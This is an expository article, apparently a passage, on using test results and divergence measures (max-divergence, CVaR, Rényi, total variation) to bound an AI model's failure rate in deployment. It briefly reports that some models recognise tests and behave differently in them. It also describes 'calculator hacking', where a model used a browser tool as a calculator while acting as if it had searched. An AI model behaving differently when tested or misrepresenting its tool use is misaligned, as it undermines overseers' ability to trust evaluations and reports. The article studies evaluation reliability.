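# Bounding a model's deployment risk from evaluation data under distribution shift

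## Evaluation risk, deployment risk and the gap between them

Before releasing an AI model, a developer runs it on a set of test cases and counts how often it fails. But the decision to release depends on how often the model will fail in use, when users supply the cases instead of the developer. Statisticians call a difference between the two sources of cases *distribution shift*. Bounding deployment risk under distribution shift means using the test results, and a limit on how far the cases in use differ from the test cases, to derive a ceiling on the average loss in use.

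### Cases, losses and risks

The *evaluation distribution*, Q, is the probability distribution from which the evaluator draws the test cases. The *deployment distribution*, P, is the probability distribution of the cases the model meets in use. A loss function ℓ assigns each case z a number between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst outcome). The *evaluation risk* and the *deployment risk* are the expected losses under the two distributions:

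$$R_Q = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(z)], \qquad R_P = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell(z)].$$

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, these are simply failure probabilities.

A case can be a prompt, a prompt with the model's response, or a whole interaction. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) treats a prompt and its response as one case. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses the opening of a real conversation plus the model's next reply. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses an entire coding session, and each of its simulated evaluations draws 3,000 sessions from a population of 4,961.

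The choice matters because a failure rate per prompt differs from a failure rate per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The model produced a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users. Similarly, when a human expert sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts them as a single trial.

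### Three sources of the gap

R_P can differ from R_Q because the inputs change, the model or the software that serves it changes, or the same behaviour is scored differently.

The most familiar source of the gap is a change in inputs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) notes that in CLINC, a public collection of queries to a virtual assistant, queries outside the assistant's scope make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture. Safety benchmarks can differ even more from ordinary use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. Evaluation inputs may also contain signs that they are tests,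 which matters because some models recognise tests and behave differently in them.

The model itself can also change. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A model that keeps learning from its users is no longer the one the evaluator tested. Even frozen weights do not guarantee identical behaviour. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that speed-ups that should in theory leave outputs unchanged can alter them through numerical error, even with random sampling switched off.

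A stricter judge that flags borderline responses will produce a higher failure rate for the same model on the same prompts. Kaur argues more generally that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule, the sampling protocol and the method of provoking failures, as well as on the model.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI separated the effect of changed inputs from the effect of a changed software environment, keeping the graders the same. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT by taking openings from conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and having GPT-5.4 write the next reply. They then repeated this with openings from GPT-5.4's own deployment. That removed the shift in inputs, so the remaining error came from differences between the test and production environments. Those differences were the main source of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator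 hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfectly faithful environment would have reduced the largest error in any category to a factor of about 2.5. The evidence comes from one developer's chat traffic and neighbouring models in one series, and the team warns against extending it to a model with substantially new abilities to act.

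### When only the inputs change

Suppose that the model, its serving software and the scoring all stay the same. Write a case as z = (x, y), where x is the input and y the response. The model then produces y from x with the same conditional probability k(y | x) in evaluation and in deployment. If the inputs have probabilities q(x) in evaluation and p(x) in deployment, then

$$Q(x,y) = q(x)\,k(y \mid x), \qquad P(x,y) = p(x)\,k(y \mid x).$$

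The *likelihood ratio*, written dP/dQ, is the number of times more probable a case is in deployment than in evaluation. Here the factor k cancels:

$$\frac{dP}{dQ}(x,y) = \frac{p(x)\,k(y \mid x)}{q(x)\,k(y \mid x)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = w(x).$$

However complicated the responses are, P and Q differ only through w(x). Now let r(x) be the expected loss on input x, averaged over the responses the model might give. Provided that q(x) is positive wherever p(x) is,

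$$R_P = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,w(x)\,r(x) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\,w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\,].$$

So the deployment risk is the evaluation loss averaged with weights w(x). Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, also reduce the problem to a risk function of the input alone. (They swap the letters, using P for the distribution of the available data.) This situation is usually called *covariate shift*, which *ReCIRC* (2026) attributes to Shimodaira (2000). An evaluator who knows w can estimate R_P directly by reweighting the test losses, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) does, although large values of w may require larger samples. In practice, the evaluator seldom knows w for each input and has at most a bound on its size or on some average of it.

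If the model or its serving software changes, k becomes a different conditional probability k′ in deployment and no longer cancels. The ratio over inputs can then equal 1 everywhere even though the risk changes. *Available Guardrails* similarly notes that when outcomes change but inputs do not, the ratios over inputs provide no information for correcting the estimate. The remedy is to treat the response as part of the case and take the ratio over pairs (x, y), which also accounts for changes in the serving software.

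If the loss ℓ changes between evaluation and deployment, the two risks can differ even when P and Q are identical. Limiting the distance between P and Q cannot bound this difference, so every bound on R_P in terms of R_Q assumes the same loss function for both risks.

### Sampling error

An evaluator never observes R_Q itself, only the average loss on n test cases, here written R̂_Q. The distance from that average to the deployment risk splits into two parts:

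$$R_P - \hat R_Q = (R_Q - \hat R_Q) + (R_P - R_Q).$$

The first bracket is sampling error. The second is the effect of the shift, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as an extra term beyond the ordinary error of a finite sample. Running more tests shrinks only the first bracket.

For a model that passes every test, the size of the sampling error follows from a short calculation. If the true failure probability is R_Q, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − R_Q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of R_Q at which this chance falls to 0.05:

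$$(1-R_Q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_Q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

When every test is clean, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, which is why this is called the "rule of three". With 3,000 clean tests the limit is about 0.1%, and with 520, the size of AdvBench, Kaur puts it at 0.57%. Drug regulators rely on the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when no patient in a trial suffers a given side effect, the drug may still cause it, but the trial supports an upper limit of 3 divided by the number of patients. When some tests fail, the rule is replaced by the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a failure probability, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. With either method,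 a 95% confidence level means that up to one evaluation in twenty will produce a limit below the true R_Q.

The limit of 0.001 assumes that the prompts are independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that passes one prompt from a template will tend to pass the others. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, both values from Kaur, the divisor is 3.4. Three thousand prompts then provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 0.0034. Kaur treats this as a first approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

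Sampling error would remain even if P and Q were the same. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, however realistic the conversations are. The more important problem here is that the 3/n limit applies only to Q. Three million tests without a failure would lower it to one in a million, but R_P could still be close to 1. In Kaur's construction, the model fails on every case in some region A, which has a tiny probability under Q and a probability near 1 under P. The tests then find no failures, although the model fails on nearly every case in use.

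### A three-category example

R_Q can also be misleading under less extreme shifts. Suppose prompts fall into three categories whose shares change between evaluation and deployment, while the model's failure rate within each category stays the same. Kulynych and Asoodeh use a similar example with different shares.

| Category | Share in evaluation (Q) | Share in deployment (P) | Likelihood ratio |
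|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.857 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.241 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |

The shift looks mild because the two large categories each change by less than a quarter of their size and the third remains rare. We compare two models that both have an evaluation risk of 0.001.

One model fails only in the third category, which makes up 0.01 of the evaluation. Its overall failure rate in evaluation is 0.001, so its failure rate within that category is 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. The category's share rises to 0.04 in deployment, so the model's deployment risk is R_P = 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004.

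The other model fails only in the first category. Its failure rate there is 0.001 / 0.70 ≈ 0.00143, and R_P = 0.60 × 0.00143 ≈ 0.00086.

With P and Q completely known, the same evaluation risk is thus compatible with deployment risks that differ by a factor of more than four and a half. In one case R_Q understates the risk fourfold; in the other it slightly overstates it. The missing fact is where the failures lie. For yes-or-no failures,

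$$R_P = R_Q \times \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\tfrac{dP}{dQ} \,\middle|\, \text{failure}\right],$$

that is, the evaluation risk times the average likelihood ratio among the cases that failed in evaluation. A model that fails equally often in every category has an average of exactly 1, and the shift leaves its risk unchanged. Trouble comes when failures concentrate in cases that are more common in use than in testing.

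If a model passes every test, the evaluator has no failures to show where it is weak. Only about 30 of 3,000 tests drawn from Q fall in the third category, so a model that fails one time in ten there, and never elsewhere, has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000.

The ratio of R_P to R_Q can vary less when the evaluation risk is high. If R_Q is 0.2, the third category can contribute at most 0.01 to it, because that category makes up only 0.01 of the evaluation distribution. Most of the failures must then lie where the likelihood ratio is 0.857 or 1.241, so R_P cannot reach four times R_Q.

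### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee about deployment therefore needs a second premise. Let D(P, Q) stand for some measure of the difference between the distributions. Every bound of this type has the form

$$R_Q \le a \quad\text{and}\quad D(P,Q) \le d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_P \le B(a,d),$$

where the function B depends on the choice of D. The test results supply a. They cannot supply d, because a record of passes and failures on cases from Q contains nothing about P. The evaluator has to get d from data on real use, from control over who may use the model and for what, or by assumption.

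Gui and colleagues bound the deployment risk by the evaluation risk plus a worst-case excess, the largest increase in risk that any distribution within the allowed distance of the data could cause. Nobody needs to know P exactly, or where the failures are, to use this bound, but it is conservative. In one of their experiments, the available data described white wines and the target population was red wines. Prediction intervals with no correction for the shift covered the true values less often than intended, while intervals built on a worst-case bound covered them far more often than intended and were extremely wide.

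If a is a 95% upper confidence limit and d is certain, the bound on R_P holds with 95% confidence. If d is also a 95% limit, estimated from samples, the two 5% chances of error can add up to 10%, so the evaluator can claim only 90% confidence.

Since the loss never exceeds 1, R_P ≤ 1 holds without any data. A bound is *vacuous* if it is no better than what holds without data, as when B(a, d) is 1 or more. In Kulynych and Asoodeh's example, a bound that adds 0.3 to the evaluation average becomes vacuous once that average reaches 0.7. A bound that is not vacuous can still be of little use. If a developer can tolerate one failure in a thousand conversations, a guarantee that the failure rate is at most 0.3 is not enough to decide whether to release the model.

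## Max-divergence: a bound that multiplies the evaluation risk

In the three-category example, no category is more than four times as common in deployment as in evaluation. A model therefore cannot fail more than four times as often in deployment as in evaluation, whichever categories its failures fall in. The max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio between a category's frequency in deployment and its frequency in evaluation.

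### Definition and direction

The max-divergence of P from Q is

$$D_\infty(P\|Q) = \ln\Big(\operatorname{ess\,sup}\frac{dP}{dQ}\Big) = \ln \sup_{A}\frac{P(A)}{Q(A)}.$$

The essential supremum is the largest value of the ratio, ignoring any set of cases with probability zero. If the possible cases form a list, it is the largest ratio for any one case. The right-hand expression ranges over all events A, where 0/0 means 0 and a positive number divided by 0 means infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the two expressions are equal. So a limit on the ratio for single cases also limits the ratio for every group of cases, including the group on which the model fails.

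The quantity has several names. The term "max-divergence" comes from work on privacy. *Capacity Bounded Differential Privacy* (2019) explains that standard differential privacy is a limit on the max-divergence between an algorithm's outputs with and without one person's data. In the theory of data compression, it is the "worst-case regret" of using a code designed for Q on data from P. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call the ratio itself a "concentrability coefficient".

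The order of P and Q matters. In the example, the ratios dP/dQ are 0.857, 1.241 and 4, so D_∞(P‖Q) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The ratios dQ/dP are 1.167, 0.806 and 0.25, so D_∞(Q‖P) = ln 1.167 ≈ 0.15.

Max-divergence can be finite in one direction and infinite in the other. Suppose half of the evaluation prompts are in English, and the developer releases the model only to English speakers, whose prompts have the same mix as the English prompts in the evaluation. Each English prompt becomes twice as probable, so D_∞(P‖Q) = ln 2. The divergence in the other direction is infinite because prompts in other languages have zero probability in deployment. More generally, van Erven and Harremoës show that if P is Q restricted to an event A, the divergence of P from Q is −ln Q(A). The factor can therefore be finite when the evaluation is broader than deployment, but it is infinite when the evaluation leaves out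 part of deployment.

The factor of 4 comes from category shares alone, which are enough here because the failure rate within each category stays the same. If the mix of prompts within a category also changes, individual prompts may have larger ratios. Grouping cases can lower the divergence but never raise it, which is one obstacle to estimating D_∞ from data.

### The bound and its premises

Write B for the largest likelihood ratio, e^{D_∞(P‖Q)}. The deployment risk is the evaluation loss averaged with weights dP/dQ, and none of these weights exceeds B. So

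$$R_P = \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\frac{dP}{dQ}\,\ell\Big] \le B\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = e^{D_\infty(P\|Q)}\,R_Q.$$

Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, call this type of inequality the standard distribution shift bound.

The equality requires the support of P to lie inside the support of Q. Otherwise the average under Q leaves out some cases that occur in deployment. The equality also requires the loss function to be the same under both distributions.

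The inequality requires a non-negative loss. Suppose a benefit counts as a negative loss, and a model has loss 0 in the first category, −1/29 in the second and 1 in the third. Its evaluation risk is 0.01 − 0.29/29 = 0, so the bound is 4 × 0 = 0, but its deployment risk is 0.04 − 0.36/29 ≈ 0.028.

The loss ℓ does not have to be bounded, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the most a single session could cost. If ℓ is the cost of repairing the damage a session causes, and its evaluation average is $2, then its deployment average is at most $8.

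Swapping P and Q also gives a lower bound. Since R_Q ≤ e^{D_∞(Q‖P)} R_P, the deployment risk in the example is at least R_Q/1.167, or 0.857 R_Q. Combined with the upper bound, this places R_P between 0.857 and 4 times R_Q. The example's two models, one failing only in the first category and the other only in the third, lie at the two ends of this range.

Sometimes the factor follows from how the system works. Suppose an evaluator tests single responses, but in deployment the system draws N responses to each prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Kulynych and Asoodeh derive the likelihood ratio for this procedure, and it never exceeds N. If single responses fail at a rate of 0.001, the returned responses therefore fail at a rate of at most 0.01 when N is 10, even if the reward model scores failures highest.

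### Why the bound suits rare failures

With B = 4, an evaluation risk of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.004. The model that fails only in the third category has exactly this deployment risk, so no smaller factor would give a valid bound. An evaluation risk of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.8, which is much too high for this pair of distributions because most of the failures must lie outside the third category. The deployment risk is highest when the model fails on every input in the third category and its remaining failures are in the second, which gives 0.04 + 0.19 × 1.241 ≈ 0.276.

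The bound shrinks in proportion to R_Q, unlike bounds that add a fixed amount to R_Q, which Kulynych and Asoodeh criticise for being loose or vacuous when the event is rare. By the rule of three, n independent tests with no failures support R_Q ≤ 3/n, and hence R_P ≤ 3B/n. The number of tests needed is therefore proportional to B. To support a deployment failure rate of at most 0.001, an evaluator needs 3,000 tests with no failures if there is no shift and 12,000 if B is 4.

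Measures that average over all cases can miss a large change in a rare event. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) demonstrates this with two distributions of a score, one used for a forecast and one in deployment. The deployment distribution mixes the forecast's distribution with a copy shifted far to the right, which has a weight of 2/N. If N is one million and the copy starts 3 units above the forecast's one-in-a-million level, scores above the copy's start have a probability of about one in 20 million under the forecast and one in 490,000 in deployment, 41 times as much. The KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over deployment cases, is still below 0.00002, while the max-divergence is ln 41, or about 3.7.

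The proof does not depend on where the failures are, so the same value of B works for every non-negative loss, such as the rate of harmful answers, the rate of factual errors, or the cost of damage. However, the bound is pessimistic for models whose failures are spread out. If a model fails equally often in every category, the bound is four times the true deployment risk.

There is some evidence that trained models often do better than the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues point to linear regression, where error under a shift depends on averages of products of the features rather than on the largest density ratio. In synthetic tasks, image benchmarks and imitation learning, they also found that neural networks were more robust to shifts in simple features than in complex ones. But these are regularities in how models generalise from training data, so an evaluator who relies on them no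 longer has a guarantee that covers every possible pattern of failures.

For yes-or-no failures, the bound becomes vacuous once the evaluation risk R_Q reaches 1/B = e^{−D_∞}, which is 0.25 in the example. If some prompts are a thousand times more common in deployment than in evaluation, this threshold falls to 0.001.

### The average loss on the worst cases

The bound so far uses only the average evaluation loss. An evaluator usually has the individual losses too, and can use them to tighten the bound when the loss takes more than two values.

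If the ratio w = dP/dQ is at most B and nothing else is known about P, the worst-case deployment risk is the largest value of E_Q[wℓ] over weights that lie between 0 and B and average 1 under Q. This value is largest when the cases with the highest losses get weight B and the rest get 0. Because the weights average 1, the cases with weight B make up a fraction 1/B of the evaluation distribution. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss on the worst 1/B of that distribution.

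To prove that no other choice of weights does better, take any number η. Because the weights average 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[w\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_Q[w(\ell-\eta)] \le \eta + B\,\mathbb{E}_Q[(\ell-\eta)_+],$$

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds because w is at most B where the loss exceeds η and at least 0 elsewhere. Now let η be the loss that separates the worst 1/B of cases from the rest. Full weight on those cases and none on the others turns the inequality into an equality. (If many cases tie at exactly η, some of them get an intermediate weight.) Hence

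$$\sup_{P:\,dP/dQ\le B} R_P = \min_{\eta}\big\{\eta + B\,\mathbb{E}_Q[(\ell-\eta)_+]\big\} = \mathrm{CVaR}_{1/B}(\ell).$$

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is a measure investors use for the average loss in the worst share of outcomes. Setting η = 0 gives B·R_Q, so the CVaR bound is never worse than the factor bound. It also never exceeds the largest loss.

When B is 4, models with the same evaluation risk of 0.2 can have very different worst-case risks, depending on how their losses are spread across cases. A model with a loss of 0.2 on every case has a worst-case risk of 0.2, because its worst quarter is no worse than the rest. A model with a loss of 0.5 on a tenth of cases and 0.167 on the others has a worst-case risk of 0.3, the average loss over its worst quarter. A model with a loss of 1 on a fifth of cases and 0 on the others has a worst-case risk of 0.8. The factor bound is 0.8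 for all three.

When each case either passes or fails, with failure probability p, the average loss over the worst 1/B of cases is Bp, capped at 1. The CVaR bound therefore equals the factor bound, and the full record of passes and failures gives no tighter bound than the failure rate alone.

Sampling several responses per prompt can still help. If only the inputs change, the ratio depends on the prompt alone, so the relevant loss is r(x), the expected loss on prompt x. An evaluator never observes r(x) directly, but repeated sampling helps to estimate it. Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of its responses to every prompt. When B is 4, treating each response as a separate case gives a bound of 0.4, but the worst-case risk is only 0.1 because r(x) is 0.1 for every prompt.

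### Deployment as a subpopulation of the evaluation

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, arrive at the same formula by asking how badly a model might perform on any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. In the present notation, P is a subpopulation of Q with share a if

$$Q = aP + (1-a)P'$$

for some other distribution P′. This implies Q(A) ≥ aP(A) for every event A, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/a. The converse also holds. If the ratio is at most B, then Q − P/B is nowhere negative, and rescaling it gives a valid P′. A limit of B on the ratio therefore means that the deployment distribution already makes up at least 1/B of the evaluation.

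In the three-category example, the evaluation is a mixture of one quarter deployment prompts and three quarters prompts from P′, which has category shares of 0.733, 0.267 and 0. Nobody knows which quarter of the test cases corresponds to deployment, so the CVaR bound assumes it is the quarter with the highest losses.

This reading can make it easier to choose B. Li and colleagues consider a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and suppose that it should work well for patients aged 50 or over of every race. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data, which corresponds to B = 20. The guarantee then covers every group of at least that size, including those defined by combinations of attributes that nobody listed. This matters because the model's errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone.

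An evaluator can also start from an acceptable level of risk and calculate how much shift the model can tolerate. Li and colleagues define a certificate of robustness as the smallest subpopulation share for which the worst-case risk is still acceptable. For yes-or-no failures, this is R_Q divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. If a model fails on 0.001 of evaluation cases and the limit is 0.01, the certificate is 0.1. The model then remains acceptable under any shift that makes no case more than ten times as common, but the certificate does not establish whether the actual shift is within that limit.

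Li and colleagues let the evaluator choose which attributes may shift, such as age, race or prompt length. They use part of the data to train a second model that predicts the loss from these attributes, then calculate the worst-case average loss on the rest, correcting for prediction errors. Choosing fewer attributes makes the result less conservative, but the result then covers only shifts in those attributes and assumes that the expected loss for given attributes stays the same.

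### Limits on the shape of the ratio

The worst-case distribution behind the CVaR bound is often implausible. It gives no probability to cases where the model does well, and its likelihood ratio is determined entirely by the model's losses. Further limits on the ratio can exclude such distributions.

Gui and colleagues consider a ratio with a lower limit a as well as an upper limit b. The worst case then gives weight b to the highest-loss cases and weight a to the others. A fraction (1 − a)/(b − a) of the evaluation receives the higher weight, and the worst-case risk is

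$$a\,R_Q + (1-a)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{(1-a)/(b-a)}(\ell).$$

In the example a is 0.857 and b is 4, so only about 4.5% of the evaluation can receive the higher weight. At R_Q = 0.2 the bound falls from 0.8 to 0.314, not far above the 0.276 that is possible with these category shares. At R_Q = 0.001 the bound stays at 0.004, because all the failures can be within that 4.5%. A lower limit on the ratio therefore doesn't tighten the bound for rare yes-or-no failures.

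Knowing which cases become more common can help even when failures are rare. Gui and colleagues suppose that the evaluator has a rough estimate of the ratio for each case. They assume only that the order of the estimates is right, so a case with a higher estimate has a true ratio at least as high. They prove that the worst-case risk under this extra condition equals the ordinary worst-case risk for smoothed losses. The smoothing sorts the cases by estimated ratio and, wherever the loss falls as the ratio rises, replaces the losses with their average.

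For the model that fails only in the first category, the failure rate falls as the ratio rises, so smoothing averages it over all three categories, giving 0.001 everywhere. The worst-case risk drops from 0.004 to 0.001, and the actual deployment risk is 0.00086. For the model that fails only in the third category, the failure rate already rises with the ratio, so smoothing changes nothing and the bound correctly stays at 0.004.

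In their experiment with white and red wines, Gui and colleagues combined the same condition with a limit on the KL divergence. Their prediction intervals reached the intended 90% coverage without being excessively wide. Intervals that treated the estimated ratios as exact covered the true values too rarely. This is only one data set, but the result fits the reasoning that the estimated ratios can be in the right order even when their sizes are wrong.

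### Averages of the ratio instead of its maximum

Since B is a maximum, a single rare type of prompt can determine it. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, use an average instead. They were studying how to combine predictors from several domains, such as reviews of books and of films, into one that works in a new domain. Their analysis rests on a bound that holds for any two distributions. For any order α greater than 1, and for losses between 0 and M,

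$$R_P \le \big(d_\alpha R_Q\big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}} M^{\frac{1}{\alpha}}, \qquad d_\alpha = \Big(\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\Big(\frac{dP}{dQ}\Big)^{\alpha}\Big]\Big)^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}.$$

The logarithm of d_α is the Rényi divergence of order α. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios, so d_α never decreases as α grows.

The case α = 2 follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares:

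$$R_P = \mathbb{E}_Q[w\ell] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell^2]} \le \sqrt{d_2\,M\,R_Q}.$$

The last step uses ℓ² ≤ Mℓ, which requires the loss to be bounded. For other orders, Mansour and colleagues replace Cauchy–Schwarz with Hölder's inequality, which allows unequal powers. As α goes to infinity, the exponent (α − 1)/α approaches 1, M^{1/α} approaches 1 and d_α approaches B. This gives the factor bound R_P ≤ B·R_Q, which no longer contains M.

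In the three-category example,

$$d_2 = \frac{0.60^2}{0.70} + \frac{0.36^2}{0.29} + \frac{0.04^2}{0.01} \approx 1.121.$$

With M = 1 and R_Q = 0.001, the bound is √0.001121 ≈ 0.033. That is about eight times the factor bound. The comparison changes when failures are common:

| Order α | Bound at R_Q = 0.001 | Bound at R_Q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.403 |
| 5 | 0.0065 | 0.449 |
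| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.593 |
| ∞ (factor bound) | 0.004 | 0.8 |

At R_Q = 0.2, the best whole-number order is 3. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) explains, for a single event, why the bound can fall and then rise as α increases. A lower order gives a smaller divergence but also a smaller exponent, which pushes a small probability up towards 1. An evaluator who knows d_α for several orders can calculate the bound for each and use the lowest.

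The order-2 bound is weak for rare failures because a limit on the average squared ratio permits a very large ratio on a small set of cases. Mansour and colleagues construct a deployment distribution that multiplies the probability of every failing case by the same number and scales down the rest. With d_2 = 1.121 and R_Q = 0.001, the multiplier is 11, so the deployment risk is 0.011. Their bound is almost tight, as they describe it, only when the divergence is large. Here it is three times the deployment risk in their construction.

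Most of the gap disappears if the averages are subtracted before applying Cauchy–Schwarz. For yes-or-no failures this gives

$$R_P \le R_Q + \sqrt{(d_2-1)\,R_Q(1-R_Q)},$$

which is 0.012 at R_Q = 0.001 and 0.339 at R_Q = 0.2.

Mansour and colleagues assumed for their main results that each input has one correct label, the same in every domain, but they also analysed labels that differ somewhat between domains. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) extends the theory to joint distributions of inputs and outputs, where an input can have several outputs whose probabilities can differ between domains.

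### A prompt type missing from the evaluation

Suppose that a type of prompt makes up one in 10,000 deployment prompts but only one in 10 million evaluation prompts. The largest ratio is then 1,000, so at R_Q = 0.001 the factor bound equals 1 and is vacuous. The order-2 bound rises only from 0.033 to 0.035, because the new type adds 0.0001²/0.0000001 = 0.1 to d_2. An average of the ratio is most useful in this situation.

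If the type is absent from Q, its ratio and D_∞ are both infinite, whether the type makes up half of deployment or one prompt in a billion. Rényi divergences of every finite order from 1 up are also infinite whenever P gives positive probability to something that Q excludes.

Estimating Q with a smoothed statistical model can hide the problem. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, note that many density estimation methods, including n-gram language models, satisfy the support conditions of the theory. But such a model can assign positive probability to a prompt that the evaluator could never have drawn as a test case.

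An infinite bound is correct for an unbounded loss, since a single untested prompt could do any amount of damage, but it is far too pessimistic for a failure probability. An untested prompt type that makes up 0.0001 of deployment can add at most 0.0001 to the failure rate, even if the model fails on it every time. An evaluator who knows an upper limit on that share can count all of it as failures and apply the factor bound to the rest. If no other prompt has a ratio above 4 and R_Q is 0.001, the deployment risk is at most 0.0001 + 4 × 0.001 = 0.0041.

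## Total variation: a bound that adds to the evaluation risk

The total variation distance between the evaluation mix and the deployment mix is the smallest share of evaluation cases that an evaluator would have to replace to turn the first mix into the second. If that share is one in ten, the replacements can add at most 0.1 to the failure rate, even if the model fails on all of them.

### Three definitions of one distance

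The total variation distance between P and Q has three equivalent definitions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = \frac12\int |dP-dQ| = \min_{X\sim P,\;Y\sim Q} \Pr(X \ne Y).$$

The first definition of total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The second is half the integral of the absolute difference between their densities, which for discrete cases is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The third uses a *coupling*, a procedure that draws a deployment case X from P and an evaluation case Y from Q together, allowing the two to depend on each other. TV is the lowest probability that X and Y differ under any coupling.

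In the three-category example, the shares change by −0.10, +0.07 and +0.03. Half the sum of the absolute changes is 0.10. The event with the largest gap is "second or third category", which has probability 0.40 in deployment and 0.30 in evaluation.

The first two definitions agree because the event with the largest gap consists of all the cases that are more common in deployment. Both distributions add up to 1, so the other cases lose what these gain, and the gain is half the total absolute change. For the third definition, the probability that X and Y both equal a given case is at most the smaller of that case's two probabilities. Here the smaller probabilities are 0.60, 0.29 and 0.01, which add up to 0.90, so X and Y must disagree at least 10% of the time. To achieve this minimum, a coupling can, with probability 0.90, draw one case in proportion to these smaller probabilities and use it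 for both X and Y. Otherwise it draws Y from the first category, and X from the second or third with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

Unlike max-divergence, TV is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so if the evaluation is within 0.06 of last quarter's traffic, and traffic has since moved by 0.04, the evaluation is within 0.10 of current traffic. When only the inputs change, the TV between prompt-response pairs equals the TV between prompts.

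Some papers leave out the factor of one half, so an evaluator needs to check which definition a published value uses. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, use the definition above but warn that others double it. *An introduction to Coupling* (2025) defines total variation as twice the largest gap over events, and in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) the distance runs from 0 to 2. Under the doubled definition, the example's distance would be 0.20. An evaluator who puts 0.20 into the formulas below gets a bound that is valid but too loose. Halving a value that already includes the one half is worse, because the resulting bound can be false.

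### The additive bound

Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and draw X and Y from the coupling with the fewest disagreements. Then

$$R_P - R_Q = \mathbb{E}[\ell(X)-\ell(Y)].$$

The difference in brackets is 0 when X and Y are the same case, and between −1 and 1 when they are not. They differ with probability TV(P,Q), so

$$|R_P - R_Q| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

For a loss between 0 and M, the difference in brackets is at most M in size, and the bound becomes M·TV(P,Q).

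With TV = 0.10, an evaluation risk of 0.001 gives an upper bound of 0.101 on deployment risk, which is 25 times the highest deployment risk that these category shares allow, 0.004. An evaluation risk of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.30, which is close to the highest possible deployment risk of 0.276.

The bound is exact for some models. A model that fails on every prompt in the second and third categories, and on none in the first, has an evaluation risk of 0.30 and a deployment risk of 0.40.

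The proof doesn't require the support of P to lie inside the support of Q, since cases that never occur in evaluation count towards TV. The loss can also be negative, because only the width of its range matters. In the earlier example where a negative loss made the factor bound fail, the losses range from −1/29 to 1, so the additive bound is about 0.103, which is above the true deployment risk of 0.028.

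### Why the loss needs a limit

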